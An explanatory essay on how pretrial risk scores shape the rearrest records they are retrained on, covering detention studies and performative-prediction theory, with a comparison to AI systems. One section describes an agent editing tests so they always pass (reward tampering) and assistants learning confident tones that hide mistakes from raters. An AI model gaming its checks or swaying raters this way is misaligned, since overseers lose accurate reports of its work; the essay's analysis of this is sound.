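# What risk scores that change their own outcomes teach about AI systems that influence their training labels

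## Risk scores, training labels and the four cases compared

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a person awaiting trial is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. More than 60 percent of the US population lives in places whose courts use one, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Developers build such a score by searching past defendants' records for features associated with rearrest. The recorded outcome, here rearrest or no rearrest, is the label.

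But the score also helps decide who is released, and a stay in jail can change whether the police arrest that person again. The score can therefore affect the labels used to train the next one. Three kinds of AI system are in a comparable position: assistants whose answers influence the people who rate them, recommenders that change what their users like, and agents that act on the environment that determines their reward. The lessons these systems can draw from the courts' experience depend on how similar the four cases are.

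### From features to recorded outcome

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, is used statewide in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah. It is a fixed, public table of points, described in *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an organisation that helps courts adopt the tool. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and past court attendance to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear in court and one for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest.

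Suppose the police arrest Dana, who is 30, for shoplifting. She has an earlier charge still pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and she missed one hearing last year. Under the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* (2020), she gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. These 4 points convert to a failure-to-appear score of 4. Assume her points for new arrest total 5, which also converts to a score of 4.

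In Utah the judge receives the score within 24 hours of the arrest, according to Utah Courts' *Frequently Asked Questions*, and it becomes public once prosecutors file charges, so lawyers on both sides can use it in their arguments. Each jurisdiction writes its own table to turn scores into recommended conditions of release, and judges may ignore the recommendation, as they often do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge saw the PSA in only some cases. The judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without the PSA and 24.5 percent with it.

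The chain runs from features to score to decision to outcome, and then into the record. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that any effect the score has on the outcome comes only through the decision.

Dana has two possible outcomes. Statisticians write Y(0) for what happens if the judge releases her and Y(1) for what happens if the judge detains her. Each is 1 if the police arrest her again within, say, two years, and 0 if they do not. The PSA is meant to predict Y(0), the outcome if she is released. We can observe only one of the two outcomes, because the judge can't both release and detain her.

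*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) sorts defendants by such pairs, but it compares cash bail with no cash bail, which need not mean jail and freedom. A "safe" defendant is not arrested again under either decision. In a "preventable" case, the defendant is arrested again only without cash bail, and in a "backlash" case, only with it. Defendants of the remaining type are arrested again under either decision.

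Suppose Dana is a backlash case. If the judge releases her, she keeps her job and stays out of trouble, and the record shows a 0. If the judge detains her, she loses her job because she spends three weeks in jail, the police arrest her again a year later, and the record shows a 1. Either entry would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the judge's decision determined whether she was arrested again.

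### Missing, mismeasured and influenced labels

Discussions of risk scores often confuse three separate faults. The first is a missing label. If the judge holds Dana until her case is over, there is no outcome under release to record. Researchers call it the problem of selective labels when a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether an applicant they turned down would have repaid. The builders of the PSA faced it from the start. Their nine datasets held 1,515,051 cases, according to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, and they kept the 746,525 (slightly less than half) in which the defendant went free at some point before trial.

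Missing labels can ruin a model even when nobody reacts to it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes an example in which the population's features and outcomes never change. A decision-maker who retrains only on accepted cases still ends up with a model at one end of the possible range, while one who sees every label ends up with a model at the other.

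A label can also measure the wrong thing. The PSA predicts new arrests, whether by custody, citation or summons, but the public presumably cares about new offences. Two people who offend equally often will have different arrest records if the police watch one of them more closely. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) presents evidence that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes varies with characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) concludes that COMPAS, another well-known risk score, is therefore biased as a measure of reoffending, though unbiased as a measure of rearrest. This fault does not come from feedback, since arrest would be just as poor a proxy for crime if no court had ever used a score.

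Dana's second arrest has neither fault, since the police did arrest her and the record is correct. But the detention caused the arrest, and a high score may have helped to cause the detention. This fault is outcome-shaping, and the comparison with AI systems depends on it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) formalizes it by writing the chance of the outcome as a function p(x, ŷ) of both the person's features x and the prediction or decision ŷ. In ordinary prediction, the chance would depend only on x.

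For a risk score that works through a judge, the function splits into two parts:

p(x, ŷ) = P(release | x, ŷ) · E[Y(0) | x] + P(detention | x, ŷ) · E[Y(1) | x]

Here E is the average over people with features x. The equation holds if, among people with the same features and score, the judge's choice is unrelated to how they would behave. It also shows that the score shapes outcomes only if it changes decisions and those decisions change outcomes. If judges ignore the score, or if detention doesn't change the average rearrest rate, then p does not depend on ŷ and there is nothing to correct. The Dane County figures suggest that the score changed decisions only a little in that county. Whether detention changes rearrests has to be judged from evidence on detention itself.

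Suppose that in a hypothetical group of defendants with Dana's features, 30 percent would be arrested again within two years if judges released them all, and 40 percent would be if judges first detained them all for a few weeks. If judges detain half of them at random, the recorded rate is 35 percent. If a risk score then leads judges to detain four in five, the recorded rate rises to 38 percent. No defendant has become more dangerous, yet a model fitted to the new records will rate the group as riskier. If detention instead lowered the chance of a new arrest, the group would look safer.

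Real records do not show the two rates separately. In the Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analyse, some judges decided without seeing the PSA. Among the cases where the tool would have recommended release, 9.8 percent of people released without cash bail had a new arrest within two years, against 14.0 percent of those given cash bail. Cash bail may have caused the gap, but the percentages would also fit if the judges had noticed something in the arrest report that the nine factors miss and set bail for the riskier people.

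A remedy for missing labels does not fix influenced ones either. The PSA's builders dropped defendants who were never released, but kept those who went home after days or weeks in jail, and that detention may have changed their labels. Liu and colleagues note that most predictive models in practice are built from pooled records like these, without accounting for which decision preceded which outcome. Such a model estimates a mixture of Y(0) and Y(1) that depends on what the courts decided in the years the data cover, rather than either one alone.

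### How assistants, recommenders and agents get their labels

An assistant such as a chatbot starts out as a language model that can continue any text. To make it useful, its developers have it write two or more answers to the same request and ask a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, which is better. People cannot rate every answer used in training, so the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the raters' choices. In its usual form, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the estimated chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B grows with r(A) − r(B). Training then adjusts the assistant so that its answers get higher numbers, commonly with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its label is the rater's choice, which the answer itself influences. If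 a confident tone makes raters overlook mistakes, the reward model will give confident answers higher numbers, and training will make them more common. A gold label, such as the known solution to a sum, would not change with the tone.

A recommender chooses which videos, songs, posts or goods to show a person. In the standard design, a model estimates the chance that the user will click on each item, the system shows the items with the highest estimates, and a log of which ones the user clicked becomes training data for the next version. The log can't show whether anyone would have clicked on items that nobody saw, so recommenders suffer from selective labels too. They may also shape outcomes more slowly. A user who has watched a month of chess videos because the system offered them may come to like chess, and the system has then partly caused the later clicks. Some developers train recommenders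 on a longer-run total, such as viewing time over several weeks, rather than only on the next click. This training rewards changes in taste that raise the total.

An agent acts in several steps, for instance by editing files and running programs until a piece of software works. During or after these steps, some procedure assigns a number called the reward. For a programming task, this might be the share of automated tests that the software passes. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely in future. The reward is the label, and it depends on the agent's actions by design, since an agent that could not affect its reward would have nothing to learn. This becomes a problem when the agent can alter the procedure that assigns the reward. An agent that edits the tests so that they always pass raises its recorded reward without doing the task, which researchers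 call reward tampering. Training then makes that edit more likely, just as it would a genuine repair.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | What the system outputs | Who or what it acts on | Recorded label | How long the loop takes | Does training give credit for changing the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial risk score | A score from 1 to 6 | The judge and, through the decision, the defendant | A missed hearing or a new arrest | Years, if it closes at all | No: the points come from a fit to past records |
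| Assistant | A written answer | The rater who reads it | The rater's choice between answers | Typically weeks or months between rounds of rating | Yes, for whatever in the answer moved the choice; usually not for lasting changes in the rater |
| Recommender | A ranked list of items | The user's attention and, over time, tastes | A click or viewing time | Minutes to days | No for a plain click predictor; yes if training targets long-run engagement |
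| Agent | A series of actions | Its environment, sometimes including the tests that set the reward | The reward | Minutes to hours within a training run | Yes, for any action in the task that raised the reward |

The loop times for the AI systems are rough estimates and differ between developers. The PSA's loop is less direct than discussions of feedback usually suggest, because its points stay fixed until somebody decides to revise them. Influenced labels can still matter before a revision, because some studies of how well the PSA predicts use records from after a community adopted it. Those records may already reflect the tool's effect on decisions.

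The last column needs the most care because it covers whether training rewards a system for its influence on outcomes. A risk score may raise or lower rearrests, but nobody set its points by trying different scores and keeping those that produced the desired rearrest outcomes. The assistant is rewarded indirectly, when a phrase sways raters in one round, the reward model learns to favor it, and the next version of the assistant uses it more. The agent may be rewarded without that delay, because an action and the reward it altered can be part of the same attempt.

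One view is that all four cases are the same statistical problem, performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives, so tests and remedies from one case should carry over to the others. A rival view is that the important distinction is whether training rewards influence, because a score that disturbs its labels by accident needs different safeguards from a system that training makes better at disturbing them. A third view is that some labels, especially the preferences of someone who has used a recommender for years, have no uninfluenced version that a correction could recover.

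## How detention changes the rearrest record a score learns from

A score shapes its own labels by affecting who is detained, which in turn affects who is rearrested. The effect of detention on rearrest is the harder of the two to check. Comparing detained defendants with released ones doesn't show this effect, because judges try to detain the riskier defendants, who would probably have more arrests later even if jail had no effect on them. Randomly choosing whom to jail would show it, but no court could ethically do that.

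### What chance assignment to a judge can tell us

*The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) describes courts that assign defendants more or less at random to one of several bail judges, who differ a good deal in how many people they release. Two people with the same charge and the same record can get different results because one had a lenient judge and the other a strict one. The judge-leniency design uses this accidental variation to estimate the effects of detention.

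Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a lenient judge detains 40 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge detains 50. Chance decided who saw which judge, so the two sets of 100 should be alike in other respects. Within two years, 35 of the lenient judge's defendants have a new arrest, and 36 of the strict judge's do. The extra arrest has to come from the ten people whom only the strict judge would detain, so for them detention raised the chance of a new arrest by 10 percentage points:

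effect of detention = (36% − 35%) / (50% − 40%) = 10 percentage points

A difference of one arrest among 200 defendants could easily be due to chance, but Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, studied over 420,000 defendants from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade counties. For each defendant, they measured the judge's leniency from all the judge's other cases that year, so that the defendant's own result could not influence the measure used to explain it. Leniency strongly predicted who went to jail. It did not correlate with the characteristics of the cases or the defendants, as we would expect if assignment was close to random.

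The division above also requires that judges differ in how many people they detain, which is easy to check, and that the choice of judge affects later arrests only through detention, which is harder to be sure of. For example, a strict judge may set a bail that the defendant manages to pay, and the fear of losing the money may then keep that defendant out of trouble. The calculation would wrongly count this as an effect of detention.

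Evidence from Philadelphia is somewhat reassuring on this point. A reform there sharply reduced the use of money bail without changing the overall release rate, and Ouss and Stevenson, whose study Dobbie and Yang cite, found no significant rise in missed hearings or new crime among the people released. It also helps that the bail judges in the two counties do not later try and sentence the same defendants.

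The last assumption is that judges differ only in how strict they are, so a stricter judge would detain anyone a more lenient judge detains. A judge who is strict on drug cases but lenient on theft violates this assumption, and the estimate then mixes people who were detained because they were assigned to that judge with people who were released for the same reason.

Even if every assumption holds, the estimate covers only defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release. They made up about 13 percent of the Philadelphia and Miami sample, and they were much more likely than other defendants to face misdemeanour or nonviolent charges. A risk score learns from everyone with a given set of features, including defendants on whom all judges would agree. The design can show that detention changes labels and in which direction, but it can't show what would have happened if a defendant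 whom every judge would detain had been released.

This method can give very different results from a simple comparison. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used judge leniency in the same two counties to compare white and Black defendants who narrowly won release. The white defendants were about 22 percentage points more likely to be rearrested before their cases ended, which means judges were holding Black defendants to a stricter standard. An ordinary regression on the same records suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

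### Fewer arrests during the case, more afterwards

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention in Philadelphia and Miami had opposite effects on rearrest before and after a case ended. It cut the chance of a new arrest by 18.9 percentage points while the case was open, because someone in jail has little opportunity to commit crimes outside, and raised it by 12.1 points afterward. They found no detectable effect over the full two years after the bail hearing.

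The two figures don't cancel exactly, and they don't have to, since a person arrested in both periods counts only once in the total. "No detectable effect" also doesn't rule out a small effect in either direction. But for anyone building a risk score, the timing of the arrests matters more than the total. Even with the same defendants and accurate arrest records, a label that covers only the months before the case ends will make detained people look safer than they would have been if released, while one that covers only the period afterwards will make them look more dangerous.

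In this study, defendants count as detained if they were not released soon after their first bail hearing, and many of them got out later. The published percentages imply that roughly 15 percent of the detained group were arrested again before their cases ended, which would be very unlikely if they had all stayed in jail.

It is less certain why arrests rise afterwards. Lost work may be the reason. Dana, the invented defendant in Section 1, lost her job because she spent three weeks in jail, but the estimates suggest that a conviction may harm employment more than missed shifts do. Detention raised the chance of a guilty verdict by 14 points, mostly because more people pleaded guilty, and lowered the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by 9.4 points. By then, the employment advantage of released defendants came entirely from people who had a job and no conviction. Dobbie,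 Goldin and Yang found no evidence that changes in job stability explained that advantage.

Results from elsewhere mostly show the same two opposing effects but differ on which is larger. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) studied hundreds of thousands of misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas, where judges detain more than half of misdemeanour defendants. Detention prevented some crime at first, but by 18 months after the hearing, detained people had 30 percent more new felonies and 20 percent more new misdemeanours than similar people who were released.

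This study compared defendants with the same features, rather than relying on which judge they happened to draw. The features included 121 categories of offence, detailed criminal history and, as the published version, *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017), specifies, the precise amount of bail set at the start. A real weakness is that two people with the same bail can still differ in whether a relative will pay it, and such a relative may also help keep them out of trouble. The estimated harms were larger with fewer controls, so they might be smaller with more controls than the study had. However, a separate comparison based on the timing of arrests, which affects how easily defendants can get bail money, gave very similar results.

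The result was different in Rio de Janeiro, where detention lowered the chance of a new arrest by 18.7 percentage points, from 28.2 percent among people released at the hearing. This estimate comes from a master's thesis, *Pretrial detention and rearrest* (Machado Ribeiro, 2019), which applied the judge-leniency design to 5,728 cases and followed the defendants for an average of 17 months. The thesis attributes this entire fall to time behind bars, but detention also affected arrests after trial. It cut arrests before trial by 26.1 points and raised them after trial by 7.1. Arrests after trial also rose in Philadelphia and Miami, but in Rio the fall before trial was much larger than the rise that followed.

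The length of detention probably accounts for much of the contrast. Detention averaged 318 days in Rio and, according to the thesis, 40 days in the Philadelphia and Miami study. The Rio average takes up about three-fifths of a 17-month follow-up, which leaves less time for an arrest after release. A misdemeanour defendant in Texas may be home within weeks, with most of the 18-month follow-up remaining. The Rio records also count only people whom the police caught in the act, so they miss arrests that followed an investigation.

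Two further American studies, both summarised by Dobbie and Yang, fall between these cases. Leslie and Pope found that the two effects partly offset each other in New York City felony cases. Gupta and colleagues studied money bail instead of detention itself, and found that assigning it in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh raised the yearly chance of a new crime by 0.7 points. The effect also depends on what happens in prison. A Norwegian study that Machado Ribeiro cites found that prison reduced later crime because inmates took part in programmes that made them easier to employ. A score developed in one place could therefore push its labels up there and down somewhere else.

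### Automatic release in Kentucky

Judge-leniency studies can't show what happens when a court releases a whole class of defendants, because there may be no judge that lenient. Kentucky did this between 2013 and 2017. People who were arrested for certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours and had low risk scores went free without bail or a judge's decision. Everyone else went through the usual hearing. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same counties before and after the change, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

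The eligible group spent 42 percent fewer hours in jail. Their rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and their rate of new arrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These increases are much smaller than the 18.9 points from Philadelphia and Miami, partly because they average over everyone eligible, and 76 percent of eligible defendants already got out within a day. Among people who no longer had to pay money bail, Albright finds one additional pretrial arrest for every ten people spared a longer stay. That is about half the Philadelphia and Miami effect, in a group selected for low risk.

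| Place | Comparison | New arrests while the case was open | New arrests over the whole follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia and Miami-Dade (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang) | Strict and lenient judges | Detention lowered the rate by 18.9 points | No detectable effect at two years |
| Harris County, Texas (Heaton and colleagues) | Similar defendants; timing of arrest | Lower in the short term | 30% more felonies and 20% more misdemeanours by 18 months |
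| Rio de Janeiro (Machado Ribeiro) | Strict and lenient judges | Detention lowered the rate by 26.1 points | Detention lowered the rate by 18.7 points at about 17 months |
| Kentucky (Albright) | Eligible and ineligible defendants, before and after | Automatic release raised the rate by 0.7 points, not significant | Not measured |

Kentucky also shows how a score can change its own labels without any change in defendants' character. Suppose someone refitted the score to records from the years of automatic release. Low-scoring defendants would have more missed hearings in these records than in the old ones, because fewer of them were in jail and fewer had money at stake. The new version would rate them somewhat less reliable, and some near the cutoff could lose automatic release. But these records would better reflect what happens under release than the old ones did, because almost everyone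 in the group had been released. The labels for high scorers would still come from a mix of released and detained defendants.

### How much scores change judges' decisions

Kentucky's programme took the decision away from the judge, but most courts only show the judge a score or a recommendation. In Philadelphia, staff used charges, personal circumstances and criminal history to place each defendant on a four-by-ten grid of bail guidelines, then presented the resulting recommendation at the hearing. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang report that judges followed it only about half the time, often setting money bail when the recommendation was not to.

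The rate at which judges agree with a recommendation doesn't by itself show whether the recommendation affects their decisions, since they might have decided the same way without it. The randomised trial in Dane County avoids this problem because judges saw the PSA in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that showing it raised agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points.

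We can use that figure to estimate roughly how much an advisory score could change its own labels. We assume, generously, that all 5.6 cases moved from release on a signature to cash bail. Arnold and colleagues report that 57 percent of defendants in the Philadelphia and Miami records met the money conditions, so about 2.4 of the 5.6 would stay in jail. If detention affected them as it affected the marginal defendants in those two counties, the group's recorded arrest rate would fall by nearly half a percentage point before their cases ended and rise by about 0.3 points afterwards.

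These numbers come from different courts, but they would have to be very wrong for the influence to be serious. Some of the changed decisions in Dane County may also have gone towards release, which would make the effect even smaller. Kentucky's rule, by comparison, raised the rate of release without any bail conditions by 50 percentage points among eligible defendants. Albright contrasts this with an earlier reform that left the choice to officials and raised the rate by 11 points. So whether a score shapes its own outcomes depends heavily on how much discretion the court leaves to the judge, which the score's formula doesn't include.

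### A score that confirms itself and one that keeps flipping

Feedback can still produce odd results when decisions follow a score closely. Take again an invented group whose rate of new arrests over a long follow-up is 30 percent if judges release everyone and 40 percent if they detain everyone. Under the court's rule, judges always detain anyone who scores 35 or more.

Suppose the first version of the score gives the group a 40, perhaps because its developers used records from a county that routinely detained such people. Judges detain them all, and 40 percent have a new arrest. The developers retrain on these records and get 40 again. If the first version had given the group a 30, judges would have released everyone, 30 percent would have had a new arrest, and retraining would have produced 30 again. Each score matches its own data perfectly, and both are stable under the theory of performative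 prediction. Only the 30 measures the outcome under release. Further data will never correct the 40, because judges release nobody in the group.

If the follow-up is shorter, so that detained people spend most of it in jail, their recorded rearrest rate is 20 percent instead of 40, while the rate for released people stays at 30. With a detention threshold of 25, the court detains a group that scores 30. The group's recorded rate then falls to 20, and the court releases the group once the score is retrained. The recorded rate goes back to 30, and after the next retraining the court detains the group again.

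| Version of the score | Long follow-up, threshold 35 | Short follow-up, threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score 40, detention, recorded rate 40 | Score 30, detention, recorded rate 20 |
| 2 | Score 40, detention, recorded rate 40 | Score 20, release, recorded rate 30 |
| 3 | Score 40, detention, recorded rate 40 | Score 30, detention, recorded rate 20 |
| 4 | Score 40, detention, recorded rate 40 | Score 20, release, recorded rate 30 |

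Keeping the older records doesn't stop the decision from flipping. If the developers begin with a year of releases and weight all years equally, the second version gives the group a score of exactly 25. Judges detain the group again, and the third version gives about 23. From then on, the decision changes at every retraining while the score moves closer to 25, which isn't the group's rearrest rate under either decision.

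Both patterns are weaker when judges sometimes ignore the score. With the long follow-up, the recorded rate is 30 percent plus a tenth of the detention rate, so a high score can confirm itself only if judges detain at least half of the group. Suppose an advisory score raises detention from 20 to 26 percent. The recorded rate rises from 32 to 32.6 percent, and the next version puts the group below the threshold whether its first score was high or low. A false alarm therefore lasts only if judges follow the score almost automatically or were already detaining about half of the group.

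The evidence on detention supports the common description of risk scores as self-fulfilling prophecies only for labels that extend well past the end of the case. Pretrial labels generally stop when the case ends, so they are more likely to make detention look like a success and the high score that led to it look mistaken. Starting the clock on the day each person leaves jail would remove this bias, but the label would still include the higher arrest rate after detention, so the score could be self-fulfilling.

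### Which cases go into a revised score

The flipping in the second example requires frequent retraining, which a fixed table of points like the PSA's doesn't get. A September article in Federal Probation (2024), a journal for officers and researchers in the federal courts, covers options for revising those courts' own score, the Pretrial Risk Assessment. Such a revision is a research project in which people decide what to change, and a court could easily use the same version for years between revisions. But a single revision based on records from a period of heavy detention is enough to start self-confirmation, and the error stays in use during a long wait for the next one.

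The rearrest record also depends on which cases the developers include. The PSA's builders left out people who stayed in jail throughout, which removed the most extreme cases of jail preventing arrests, but they kept people like Dana, who went home after three weeks. If a court held every member of a group until trial, the group would vanish from the data. Developers of the next version would have to estimate the group's risk from people with similar features, and no recorded outcome could show whether the estimate was good.

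### When detention changes the next set of features

Detention can change a score's features as well as its label, because it affects the record a person brings to their next court case. Heaton and colleagues found that detained defendants in Harris County were 14 percentage points more likely to be convicted than similar released defendants and 17 points more likely to be sentenced to jail. Some of those convicted may well have been innocent. A person held on a minor charge can often go home at once by pleading guilty in exchange for time already served, and someone with a job or a flat to lose has a strong reason to accept.

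At the next arrest, the PSA adds a point for that conviction. But release can also add points, because people who are free can miss hearings. In Philadelphia and Miami, release raised the chance of a missed court date by 15.6 percentage points, and one recent missed hearing adds 2 points to the PSA's failure-to-appear total. For a defendant with no earlier convictions or missed hearings, detention would add an average of 0.14 points through extra convictions, while release would add about 0.31 through missed hearings. These figures are only an illustration, because they combine estimates from two counties with a point table used elsewhere. The gap is probably smaller for people with no offences in the past year, since Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention affected their convictions more and release affected their attendance less.

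Whether detention raises a person's next score therefore depends on which score the court uses, what was already on the person's record and how long each entry counts. In Philadelphia and Miami, detention had no detectable effect on how many people were arrested again within two years and so had a reason to come back before a bail judge. It did change the timing. Detained people had fewer new arrests while their case was open and more after it ended, when any conviction was already on their record.

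Collecting better labels would not solve this problem. Even if researchers learned what would have happened had each defendant been released, the score would still treat a guilty plea entered to get out of jail like any other conviction, and that conviction would add a point to the defendant's score at the next hearing.

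## The view that all four cases are one statistical problem

Standard machine learning assumes that a model has no effect on the source of its data. Detention breaks this assumption because it affects both rearrest labels and the criminal records used in a person's next score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption and keeps most of the remaining theory. Its examples include bank loans, traffic forecasts, police patrols and recommendations, and we can describe assistants and agents in the same notation. If the four cases are one problem, any general theorem about performative prediction applies to each of them.

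### A map from models to data

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers its developers choose or fit, such as the points in the PSA's table. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that would appear if someone used the model with parameters θ. Each case z = (x, y) consists of a person's features x and the recorded label y. D includes the effects of the judge, the jail and the police, because they act after the model produces a score and before the label is recorded.

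The function p(x, ŷ) in Section 1 is a narrower version of D(θ) in which the prediction can change only the label. D(θ) also allows the features to change, as when detention leads to a conviction or loan applicants rearrange their finances to suit a bank's model.

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as a causal intervention. D(θ) therefore describes what would happen under any model, including models nobody has tried. A court that has used only one table of points has observed D at only one value of θ.

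To judge a model we need a loss ℓ(z; θ), such as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues define a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data produced by deploying that same model. A deployed model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data produced by the deployed one. Developers who retrain a stable model on its own data get the same model back.

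Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, using numbers invented here, that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time after a forecast of 50 percent, and that each 10-point increase in the forecast raises that rate by 2 points.

| Forecast | Chance of heads given | True rate that follows | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data gathered under a forecast of 50% | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
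| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The forecast with the smallest error overstates the rate by almost 7 points, so it is not calibrated. Overstating the rate adds to the error directly, but it also pushes the coin further from an even chance, which makes it easier to predict.

### When retraining settles down

Suppose the coin's forecaster starts at 70 percent, observes 74 percent heads and changes the forecast to match. With repeated updates, the rate rises to 74.8 percent, then to 74.96, and the forecasts approach 75. Each update removes four-fifths of the remaining gap.

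Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this when the data respond weakly enough to the model, specifically when ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can shift for each unit of change in θ. The size of a shift depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The curvature γ is how sharply the loss bends upward around its lowest point. The smoothness constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change.

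If two versions of a model differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, this moves its lowest point by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the difference between any two versions by at most εβ/γ. When the condition holds, this factor is below 1, so repeated retraining shrinks all differences towards zero and every starting point leads to the same stable model.

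If any one of these requirements fails, retraining may never settle. For example, the loss could be a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, whose slope has the same sign as the θ currently in use. If θ is positive, the loss is lowest at −1. Once the developers change θ to −1, the slope reverses and the loss is lowest at 1. The model jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data respond, because the minimum of a sloped line is always at one end and moves to the other end when the slope changes sign.

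Courts can easily violate the condition on ε. If judges detain everyone above a cutoff, a tiny change in the score can turn release into detention, and the rearrest rate changes abruptly. The score in Section 2 that flipped at every retraining had this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin's public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and graduation rates jump at that cutoff. When outcomes jump like this, there may be no stable model. The paper also cites a result by Anagnostides and colleagues that even with a smooth response, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable once ε exceeds γ/β.

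Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting developers choose at random among several versions of a model. They update the model with a "no-regret" method, whose total loss over many rounds is nearly as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A uniform random choice among all the versions such a method produces is approximately stable, whatever D is. The proof uses the fact that the no-regret guarantee holds even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the current model. A population that reacts to a model can't be harder to deal with than this opponent, and the remaining sampling noise averages out.

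Refitting to all records so far is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly curved, and the departure from stability then shrinks roughly as log(T)/T over T rounds. A recommender that updates every night can soon reach a large T, but a court that revises its score once a decade can't. The court would also have to justify choosing a defendant's score at random.

Even when a score becomes stable, that may have little value. In the version of Section 2's example where developers kept all the older records, the score moved towards 25. A random choice among the score's versions is close to stable, because no single score would fit the pooled records much better, but 25 is not the group's rearrest rate under either release or detention. In their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, because the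 data these models produce never give developers a reason to change them. Developers can check whether a model is stable using current data alone, but to check whether it is optimal, they would need to know what data other models would have produced.

For strongly curved losses, Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This is some reassurance when influence is weak. On the rough estimate in Section 2, showing judges an advisory score changed recorded arrest rates by less than half a percentage point, so a stable version of such a score should be close to an optimal one. The bound is of little use for a score that determines detention automatically.

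Even an optimal model may be undesirable, because the loss measures prediction error. Suppose 60 percent of a group would be rearrested after release and 80 percent after detention. A correct forecast of 80 percent has an average squared error of 0.16, against 0.24 for a correct forecast of 60 percent, so the optimal model assigns the score that gets everyone detained. Kim and Perdomo point out that a loss can also reward good outcomes. Here the loss could count rearrests, and the optimal model would then assign the score that gets everyone released.

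### Calibration on outcomes the forecast has shaped

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and change the economy it described. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied in 1954 that some forecast would still come true if the outcome varied continuously with it. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, we can see this by plotting the outcome against the forecast inside a square. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right has to touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

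That argument shows that such a forecast exists but gives no practical way to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a method that works even if the response has jumps. For each new case, an algorithm looks for a forecast at which its past overestimates and underestimates on similar cases cancel out. After many cases, the developers keep all the forecasting rules the algorithm used and apply one, picked at random, to each new person. The resulting predictor is close to calibrated on outcomes it has influenced, both overall and within any groups the developers listed in advance.

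Perdomo then shows how weak this guarantee can be. In the example, there are no features to predict the event from. If the forecast is 50 percent or less, the event's probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast. If the forecast is more than 50 percent, the probability is one point lower. Every individual forecast is therefore wrong by one point. But a predictor that forecasts 50 percent half the time, and slightly more than 50 percent the other half, is right on average.

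This calibrated predictor is almost useless. Its forecast never moves noticeably from a half, so it explains none of the variation in outcomes, and it keeps the event happening about half the time, which makes that variation as large as possible. The average squared error is about 0.25, the highest any forecast could produce here. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen only 1 percent of the time and reduce the error to 0.01. A forecast of 1 would make the event almost certain, and the error would be just as small.

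An analyst could catch it by separating the forecasts of exactly 50 percent from those just above. The event follows 51 percent of the forecasts at exactly 50 percent and about 49 percent of those just above. Perdomo's theorem covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, as most practical checks do, since analysts usually group similar scores together. The calibration method also assumes that forecasts influence labels but don't change features, which doesn't hold for a person whose detention led to a conviction.

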